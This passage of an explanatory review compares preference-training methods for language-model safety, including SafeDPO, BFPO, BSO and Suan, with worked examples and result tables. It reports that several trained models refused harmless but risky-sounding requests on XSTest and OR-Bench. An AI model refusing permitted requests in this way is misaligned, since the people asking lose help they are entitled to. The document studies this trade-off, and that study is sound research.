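On prompts designed to draw unsafe answers, Self-MOA improved the safety score from an automatic evaluator by an average of 41.2% over the models without safety training, but the helpfulness score fell by 9.4%. Self-MOA also scored 17.1% better on safety than MODPO, which was trained on about 70,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, 6 to 11 times as much data as Self-MOA used. Human raters, who scored answers to 30 prompts per model, found a smaller advantage.

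| Model | No safety training | MODPO on PKU-SafeRLHF | Self-MOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.10 | 2.13 | 3.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.97 | 3.67 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.43 | 3.37 | 3.83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.77 | 3.80 | 3.67 |

Self-MOA was safer on two of the four models and less safe on the other two. Its higher average comes mostly from Gemma 2, where training on PKU-SafeRLHF barely helped. With 30 prompts and one rater per answer, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

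Both sides of the comparison used MODPO, so it tests the two datasets, not whether safety scores improve on plain DPO. The scores may also have had little effect. Saha and colleagues set the weights to 0.99 for safety and 0.01 for helpfulness. MODPO's original formula divides by the helpfulness weight, which makes λ equal to 99 and led to very large updates. They therefore removed the division, which also reduces λ to 0.99 and makes the helpfulness labels count about a hundred times as much relative to the scores.

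Their printed formula also multiplies the safety margin by β. With β at 0.1 and safety scores between 0 and 1, even the largest safety difference would move a pair's starting weight only from 0.5 to 0.475 or 0.525. If the code matches the formula, the training was nearly identical to ordinary DPO on helpfulness labels. The models may have become safer because the helpfulness judge preferred constructive refusals, or because the attacks targeted each model's current weaknesses. Running DPO on the same pairs without the safety scores would show whether the margin contributed anything.

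### UPO gives each response its own weight

The imitation term that UPO adds to KTO gives a response more weight if it scores better than expected for its prompt. Badrinath and colleagues maximise

$$L_{\text{KTO}} + \gamma\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}A(x,y)\Big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

where $R$ is the auxiliary score, $V$ is the expected score for the prompt, and their difference, $A$, is called the advantage. A small network attached to the language model learns to estimate $V$. The constant γ sets the strength of imitation, and α sets how sharply it depends on the advantage.

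The exponential comes from the same result that underlies DPO. If the developer cared only about the auxiliary score, the best model would multiply the reference probability of each response by $\exp(\alpha A/\beta)$. UPO approximates that model by imitating stored responses, each weighted by this factor. This avoids generating new text, but it treats the stored responses as if the reference model had written them, when many came from people or other models.

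This second term doesn't need pairs because it never compares two responses. Suppose a prompt has an expected score of 0.90. Its chosen response is an insult that scores 0.10, and its rejected response is polite and scores 0.98. With α at 0.5, the researchers' setting, and β at 0.1, the insult gets an imitation weight of 0.018 and the polite response gets 1.49. KTO still makes the insult more likely because annotators chose it, but the model also learns to imitate the rejected response, which MODPO could never make it do with this label.

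The imitation weight in UPO's second term can be tiny but never negative, so the term doesn't directly lower the probability of any response. An unsafe response becomes less likely only when other responses become more likely, or when KTO lowers its probability because annotators rejected it. This matters most when every stored response to a prompt is unsafe. If two abusive responses score 0.20 and 0.30, and the expected score is 0.25, their weights are 0.78 and 1.28. The model then imitates both about as strongly as it imitates an ordinary polite answer, because the advantage measures safety relative to the expected score for that prompt.

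For most of the Pinterest data, the weights would have differed little. In the example above, polite responses that score 0.98 and 0.99 get weights of 1.49 and 1.57. UPO's second term therefore works much as it did with random scores, except that it mostly filters out the rare insult. It can also overpower the preference labels. KTO's push on a response's log-probability can't exceed β/4, or 0.025. If the two terms enter training as published and γ is at its usual 0.5, the imitation push on a typical polite response is about 0.75, or 30 times as strong.

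Such strong imitation keeps the model close to human-written text, which may be why UPO avoided the long, rambling responses of DPO and KTO. On LLaMA 13B, reducing γ from 0.5 to 0.3 changed the violation rate from 23.8% to 20.1%, a difference within the error bars.

Removing the pairs was not enough on its own to lower the violation rate. Badrinath and colleagues also tested DRO-V and A-LOL, two other methods that train on the scores without comparing responses. On the most unsafe 10% of prompts, the violation rate was 39.2% for DRO-V and 67.7% for A-LOL, compared with 36.2% for SFT and 28.2% for UPO. All of the score-based methods trained on ratings from the classifier that later judged them, so this shared advantage can't explain why UPO did better than the others.

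### The ranking theorem says little about real models

Badrinath and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for scores. They argue that, with $|\mathcal{S}|$ possible prompts and $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible responses to each, learning the exact order of all responses to every prompt takes on the order of $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|\log|\mathcal{A}|$ comparisons, but only one score for each response.

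The proof treats the task as sorting a list. Eight responses to a prompt can be ordered in 40,320 ways. Each comparison has two outcomes, so 15 comparisons can distinguish at most 32,768 orders. Sorting the responses therefore takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, but only 8 scores. The paper states the result with the notation for an upper limit, but the argument depends on this lower limit.

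The gap grows slowly with the number of responses. The minimum is 8,530 comparisons for 1,000 responses, or about 8.5 per response, and about 18.5 per response for a million. The theorem gives scores only this logarithmic advantage, and it assumes that every score is exact.

The theorem makes comparisons look more efficient than they are for preference data. A sorting algorithm chooses each comparison after seeing the earlier results, while a preference dataset is usually complete before training starts. Only a direct comparison can establish the order of two neighbours in the ranking, and any two responses could be neighbours. To guarantee the exact order of 1,000 responses, a fixed dataset would therefore have to include all 499,500 possible pairs, and it would need even more labels if annotators sometimes make mistakes.

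But no training method learns a complete ranking from either kind of data. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token responses, far too many to score each one. A model has to generalise from a tiny sample, so the number of labels it needs depends on how much of what it learns from one response applies to others. In the earlier theoretical model, where a single weight described safety, as few as 14 safety pairs could be enough.

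A better argument for scores is that a comparison can't show that both responses are bad. Badrinath and colleagues give an OpenAssistant example in which a user asked for the worst profane words and the chosen response was a rant about hating human stupidity. A score can mark such a response as unacceptable, although UPO loses some of this information by subtracting the expected score for the prompt.

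### Newer work pushes low-scoring responses down

In *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, Guo, Li and Chen (2025) propose PRO, a method whose scores can be negative. They start from DPO and average its update over all possible comparisons. One part of the averaged update raises or lowers each response's probability according to its win rate minus one half. The other part keeps the model close to the reference model and doesn't depend on the labels.

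PRO can therefore replace the win rate with any rating, as long as the ratings average zero. Training then raises the probability of above-average responses and lowers that of below-average ones. To keep the lost probability from moving to responses outside the dataset, PRO treats all of those as one large response and includes it in the part of the loss that holds the model near the reference. Unlike MODPO's margin or a better classifier, this addresses likelihood displacement directly.

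One of their experiments used Pythia 6.9B and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, both of which were also used in the Pinterest study. DPO's responses again became much longer during training as its win rate fell. KTO's average response length rose from 113.6 to 235.6, and its win rate also fell. PRO kept both length and win rate steady using the same preference labels and no safety scores, which supports the view that the loss itself contributed to the rambling in the Pinterest study.

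Guo and colleagues also made one kind of label very rare by marking each response as desired or undesired, then discarding 99% of one class. The win rates below compare the model's answers with the dataset's preferred responses. "Retuned" means the researchers strengthened the part of the loss that keeps the model close to the reference model.

| Training data | KTO | PRO, original setting | PRO, retuned |
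|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of desired responses kept | 22.6% | 5.6% | 57.2% |
| 1% of undesired responses kept | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.6% |

With few desired responses, PRO at first did worse than KTO, and both models produced meaningless repetition. Retuning raised PRO's win rate above the 53.4% it had reached on the full dataset. So training can still work when one class of labels is rare, but settings that work on balanced data can fail badly.

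A dataset with few unsafe responses is closer to the second row, where undesired responses were rare. There KTO did almost as well as PRO, and both came close to their usual performance. However, "undesired" meant only that annotators had preferred another response, and the judge combined harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness in a single verdict. A model could therefore have lost most of its learned safety behavior with little effect on these win rates.

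## Does labelling each response as safe or unsafe help?

MODPO can weaken a preference label that favours an unsafe response, but it can't reverse one. A developer who knows which responses are unsafe can instead correct the label before training. This requires only a yes-or-no safety flag on each response. PKU-SafeRLHF already includes these flags, and a classifier can supply them for other datasets.

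### SafeDPO corrects the pairs before training

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) starts from the goal of a model that is as helpful as possible and never gives an unsafe response. It sets the hidden score of every unsafe response to minus infinity, so DPO's best model gives those responses a probability of zero. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a safe response would also always be preferred to an unsafe one.

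Real helpfulness labels don't follow that pattern, so SafeDPO edits the pairs to fit it. It keeps a pair if the chosen response is safe. If the chosen response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, it swaps them. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest under the roof, and the dataset contains four answers:

- A explains how to keep people away and what a pest controller will do.
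- B says only "I can't help with that."
- C gives detailed instructions for burning the nest out with petrol.
- D says only "Just burn it."

| Helpfulness label | Safety flags | What SafeDPO does | Pair used in training | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | Both safe | Keeps it | A over B | 0 |
| A beats D | Safe, unsafe | Keeps it | A over D | Δ |
| C beats B | Unsafe, safe | Swaps it | B over C | Δ |
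| C beats D | Both unsafe | Discards it | None | None |

The margin Δ strengthens training on pairs that set a safe response against an unsafe one. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \Delta\big)$$

With Δ at 10, as in the main experiments, the starting weight of such a pair rises from 0.5 to 0.99995. It doesn't fall back to 0.5 until the gap in implicit reward reaches 10. With β at 0.1, that requires the safe response to become $e^{100}$ times more likely relative to the unsafe one, so these pairs may keep nearly their full weight for most of training.

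Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the best model. The corrected labels always favour the safe response, so the ideal gap between a safe and an unsafe response is infinite with or without the margin. In the earlier model with a single weight for safety, swapping reduces the share of contradictory labels, $e$, to zero, so the ideal weight, $\ln((1-e)/e)$, has no upper limit. How safe the model becomes therefore depends on how long and how hard the developer trains it.

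### The same pairs can make a model safer or less safe

Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a version of the dataset with about 27,000 training pairs. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate the dataset's responses. They compared SafeDPO with several versions of DPO and with Safe RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm.

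| Training | Safe answers, Beaver judge | Safe answers, GPT-4 judge | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.5% | 53.0% | 0.0 |
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 37.6% | 43.4% | 10.0 |
| The same, without pairs whose chosen response is unsafe | 49.8% | 58.7% | 9.1 |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 75.7% | 83.8% | 0.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 89.0% | 96.6% | 4.2 |
| SafeDPO | 96.9% | 100.0% | 4.6 |

The helpfulness scores come from a reward model, rescaled so that SFT scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

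Training DPO on harmlessness labels instead of helpfulness labels raised the share of safe answers from 37.6% to 75.7%. This is the most useful comparison for the question of sparsity because only the labels differed. Both runs used the same starting model and the same pairs, so unsafe responses were equally common in both training sets.

As at Pinterest, DPO on helpfulness labels produced a less safe model than SFT did, although this dataset contains many unsafe responses. Contradictory labels can therefore reduce safety even when safety examples aren't scarce.

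### Swapping contradictory pairs worked much better than removing them

Removing every pair with an unsafe chosen response made the model only slightly safer than SFT. Kim and colleagues then added the margin to each version of DPO, which makes it easier to see what the swapped pairs contribute. The runs below all used a margin of 10, and their figures differ slightly from those in the main comparison, apparently because they come from a separate evaluation.

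| Pairs used in training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, helpfulness labels | 51.6% | 9.2 |
| Only pairs whose chosen response is safe | 62.1% | 8.8 |
| The same pairs plus the swapped ones (SafeDPO) | 97.2% | 4.9 |
| All pairs, harmlessness labels | 93.9% | 3.4 |

Training on all pairs with helpfulness labels and a margin amounts to MODPO with yes-or-no safety scores. A contradictory pair starts with a weight of about 0.00005, so the margin almost removes it from training. Yet only 51.6% of the model's answers were safe, compared with 38.6% without a margin. This supports the objection that MODPO can keep a contradictory label from affecting training but can't use it to teach the model the opposite preference.

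Adding the swapped pairs, in which annotators found the unsafe response more helpful, raised the share of safe answers by 35 percentage points. Without these pairs, the training data have no examples of what to do when helpfulness and safety conflict. But swapping also increases the number of informative pairs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having more pairs from the effect of including those conflicts.

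A similar problem appeared outside language modelling. PRESA (2025), a method for control tasks, learns from comparisons between segments of behaviour. It failed to learn safe behaviour when its developers removed the pairs in which the preferred segment was unsafe.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the margin can't replace editing the pairs. That is clear for helpfulness labels but less clear for harmlessness labels. With harmlessness labels, the margin raised the share of safe answers from 76.8% to 93.9%, within about 3 points of SafeDPO. They also report that SafeDPO without a margin was about as safe as Safe RLHF, so both the editing and the margin seem to matter.

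### SafeDPO also refused more harmless requests

XSTest has 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game, and 200 harmful ones. SafeDPO gave no unsafe answers to the harmful prompts, but it fully or partly refused 12.4% of the harmless ones. DPO trained on harmlessness labels answered 81.5% of the harmful prompts safely and refused 4% of the harmless ones. Safe RLHF answered 84.5% of the harmful prompts safely and refused 3.2% of the harmless ones.

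Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to SafeDPO's strict goal, which allows no unsafe responses. Methods that allow a small average amount of harm leave room for the model to answer borderline requests. The swapped pairs may also teach the model to refuse more broadly than intended, since each one rewards a less helpful answer.

SafeDPO's lead over Safe RLHF looked much smaller in human ratings. Five annotators rated answers to 100 questions and considered 94.3% of SafeDPO's answers safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for SFT. They found about half of the answers helpful for each of SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, compared with 86.8% for SFT.

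Those helpfulness ratings don't mean that SafeDPO ruined the model, because the researchers had told the annotators to count an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the request was harmful. GPT-4, by contrast, tended to give harmful answers low helpfulness scores, which favoured SafeDPO. A fairer comparison used only questions that both models had answered safely. In that comparison, GPT-5.1 preferred SafeDPO's answer to Safe RLHF's 59.7% of the time.

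SafeDPO's clearest advantage over Safe RLHF is training speed. SafeDPO took about 23 minutes to train, while Safe RLHF took nearly 10 hours, including the time to train its two scoring models.

### Is it wise to discard pairs with two unsafe responses?

SafeDPO discards pairs in which both responses are unsafe because the ideal model would never give either response, so their order shouldn't matter. But a model in training may still give such responses, and it could benefit from learning which is worse. Discarding these pairs can also remove a prompt from the data altogether. If the model that produced the data answered a prompt unsafely both times, it probably needs more training on that prompt. In an earlier release of PKU-SafeRLHF, both responses were unsafe in almost half of the pairs.

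Keeping pairs in which both responses are unsafe is also risky, because a preference label can make the less unsafe response look like a good one. For example, "Just burn it" can look good when the alternative is instructions for using petrol.

The margin experiments give a rough estimate of what is lost by keeping or discarding pairs with two unsafe responses. With helpfulness labels, the run that kept these pairs produced about 10 points fewer safe answers than the run without them. With harmlessness labels, the run that kept them came close to SafeDPO. Discarding them therefore probably caused little loss here, but the test prompts came from the same dataset as the training data. The loss might be larger for kinds of requests that had only unsafe responses in training.

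### Other ways to use the same information

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, keep all the pairs. Their method, BFPO, ranks four kinds of response to a prompt from best to worst: helpful and safe, unhelpful but safe, harmful with little help, and harmful with detailed help. For the wasps' nest, the order is A, B, D, C.

To apply this ranking, BFPO gives each pair a number:

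$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}\,S_h - \tfrac{1}{2}\,S_u - \alpha$$

Here $S_h$ is 1 if the more helpful response is safe and 0 if it is unsafe, and $S_u$ is defined the same way for the less helpful response. The constant α shifts all the values. The table uses α = 0.5.

| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Value of g | Response favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | D, unsafe | 1.0 | A |
| A, safe | B, safe | 0.5 | A |
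| C, unsafe | D, unsafe | −0.5 | D |
| C, unsafe | B, safe | −1.0 | B |

(The paper suggests a negative α for separating unsafe responses, but that would favour C over D, so the sign appears to be a slip.)

BFPO compares the log-odds of the more helpful response over the less helpful one with their value at the start of training. Its loss is the squared difference between that change and a target of $g/\tau$. With τ at 0.1, the target for A over D would be 10, so the odds of A over D should rise about 22,000-fold. Once the model reaches the target, BFPO stops increasing the gap, whereas SafeDPO's ideal gap is infinite.

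Zhang and colleagues report that BFPO improved the harmlessness of open models by 15% with a public dataset, and by 13% with only 1,500 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, while preserving helpfulness. The 13% improvement came from a model that had already undergone preference training. In a small simulation, BFPO recovered the intended ranking of responses, while DPO and IPO did not.

BFPO's rule for two unsafe responses is only a rough guide, because a less helpful answer isn't always less dangerous. A one-line answer naming an effective poison could do more harm than a page of vague advice.

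Duan and colleagues' method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization, avoids having to choose a winner between two bad responses. It uses only the rejected responses from the dataset and contrasts them with responses sampled from the model itself. The model can learn to avoid the petrol instructions without being trained on "Just burn it" as a preferred answer. But the method depends on the model's own responses being better than the rejected ones, which is more likely if the model has already had some safety training.

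Another option is to keep the two sets of labels apart. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains one model on helpfulness and another on harmlessness, then combines the resulting parameter changes. It reports better results than training on a single set of labels that puts safety first. Combining the changes after training also lets a developer adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without relabelling the data.

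### Making the safety pairs count more

SafeDPO's margin can't fully compensate for rare safety pairs because a pair's weight can't exceed 1. At the start of training, even a very large margin at most doubles the usual weight of 0.5. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) removes that limit.

BSO swaps and discards pairs just as SafeDPO does, and its family of losses includes SafeDPO's. The version that Nguyen and colleagues prefer gives each pair the weight

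$$W(R) = \frac{R^{1+\lambda} + R^{-\lambda}}{s}$$

When a safe response is chosen over an unsafe one, $R$ is the exponential of the safety margin minus the current gap in implicit reward. When both responses are safe, the margin is zero, so $R$ starts at 1. The constant λ controls how fast the weight grows with $R$, and $s$ sets its scale.

Automatic judges rated BSO safer and more helpful than SafeDPO on both Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, with a smaller gap on Llama. In the tests on Qwen, a margin of 30 and a λ of 0.2 worked best, but that setting was only slightly safer than SafeDPO. Safety and helpfulness both fell sharply when λ was 0.6 or higher.

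At the best setting, $s = 4$, the published formula gives two safe responses DPO's usual starting weight of 0.5, but it gives a safe response paired with an unsafe one an implausible starting weight of about $10^{15}$. The training must have limited such updates in some other way, perhaps by capping the size of the gradient, so the reported gains may depend on that limit as much as on the formula.

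The fall at high λ suggests that a developer can't make up for a shortage of safety pairs simply by weighting them ever more heavily. Nguyen and colleagues take the fall to mean that the remaining pairs, in which both responses are safe, help keep the model useful.

### DPO did well when its labels came from safety flags

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) compared their method of the same name with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO on models from eight families, including Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. They started with versions that had no instruction or safety training, fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions, and then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K.

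The table averages the published results over the eight models. Attack success is also averaged over four sets of harmful requests. OR-Bench, like XSTest, contains harmless requests that sound risky. A language model scored the quality of answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5.

| Training | Attack success | Refusals on XSTest | Refusals on OR-Bench | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 41.8% | 4.2% | 1.9% | 4.3 |
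| IPO | 26.1% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 4.3 |
| DPO | 6.1% | 25.3% | 31.7% | 3.9 |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 17.7% | 20.6% | 3.2 |
| Suan | 11.7% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 4.4 |

DPO reduced average attack success to below 10% in all eight models. Cherednichenko and Klypa built their DPO pairs from the safety flags, apparently with the safe response always chosen and the unsafe one rejected, so almost every pair was informative. Their result is consistent with the SafeDPO paper, where DPO made a model less safe, because that experiment used helpfulness labels.

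Ordinary DPO, without safety scores or a margin, learned to avoid most harmful answers when the pairs clearly showed the difference between safe and harmful ones. This is strong evidence that binary comparisons can teach safety. It also fits the sparsity explanation, since the safety signal was plentiful. But the experiment didn't test DPO when such pairs were rare, so it doesn't establish how scarce they must become before DPO fails.

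The safety gain came with many unnecessary refusals, as in the Singlish experiment. SafeDPO was safer than DPO but refused fewer harmless requests. It may have refused fewer because it kept pairs with two safe responses, which gave it some examples where the more helpful response was preferred.

Cherednichenko and Klypa describe IPO's safety gains as marginal, but the gains varied greatly between models. Average attack success fell from 46% to 11% on Llama 3.1 but only from 31% to 26% on Qwen 3. IPO trains toward a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so a smaller safety gain is plausible. If that gap were a log-ratio of 5, IPO would stop widening it there, while DPO with β at 0.1 would still give the pair a weight of 0.38.

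SafeDPO's low quality score may be partly due to the training settings. Cherednichenko and Klypa used a learning rate 200 times as high as in the original SafeDPO experiments. They trained a small set of added parameters, which usually calls for a higher rate, but large steps combined with a strong margin could still damage a model. Kim and colleagues had already found that a margin of 50 made answers less helpful. Quality fell much more on Gemma 2 (from 4.37 to 2.13) than on Falcon 3 (from 4.34 to 4.01). When quality collapses, a low attack success rate can mean only that the model no longer gives useful answers to anything.

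Suan addresses this by giving a pair almost no weight soon after the model ranks it correctly. The weight depends on how much more likely the chosen response already is than the rejected one. A second term keeps the probabilities of both responses close to the reference model's, which also counters likelihood displacement. Suan improved safety less than DPO did but kept refusals low and answer quality high.

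That comparison favours Suan somewhat. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on Llama 3.1 using three of the tests that also appear in the results, while the other methods used their default settings. They also left more elaborate jailbreaks for future work.

### Safety flags can't supply missing examples

Safety labels let SafeDPO correct a preference for an unsafe response by swapping it with the safe one, but this works only if the pair contains one of each. Suppose 50 of 10,000 pairs do, and 11 of those favour the unsafe response. SafeDPO can correct the 11, but the model still has only 50 pairs from which to learn the difference between safe and unsafe responses, and perhaps none for some kinds of harm.

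At Pinterest, SafeDPO would have left most of the contradictory pairs unchanged, because the classifier considered both responses safe.

Ordinary pairs would also still interfere. In the earlier example with a single weight for compliance, correcting every safety label reduces that weight from 0.74 to 0.69. Even adding an unlimited margin reduces it only to 0.61, so the model would still favour complying with harmful requests.

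When unsafe responses are rare, mistakes in the flags also matter more. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 pairs have an unsafe chosen response and a safe rejected one, while the other 990 contain only safe responses. If Llama Guard set the flags with the error rates that Ji and colleagues measured, and its errors on the two responses were independent, SafeDPO would correctly swap about 6 pairs and wrongly swap about 51. The margin would give the wrong swaps as much extra weight as the correct ones. Ordinary conversations should produce fewer false alarms, but a developer would still need to check the flagged pairs by hand.

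Someone has to write or sample the missing responses. This is easiest for the pairs SafeDPO discards, because one good refusal can be paired with each of the two unsafe responses to make two informative pairs. For a harmful request that has only safe responses, the developer needs an unsafe one, which Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues obtained with jailbreaks.
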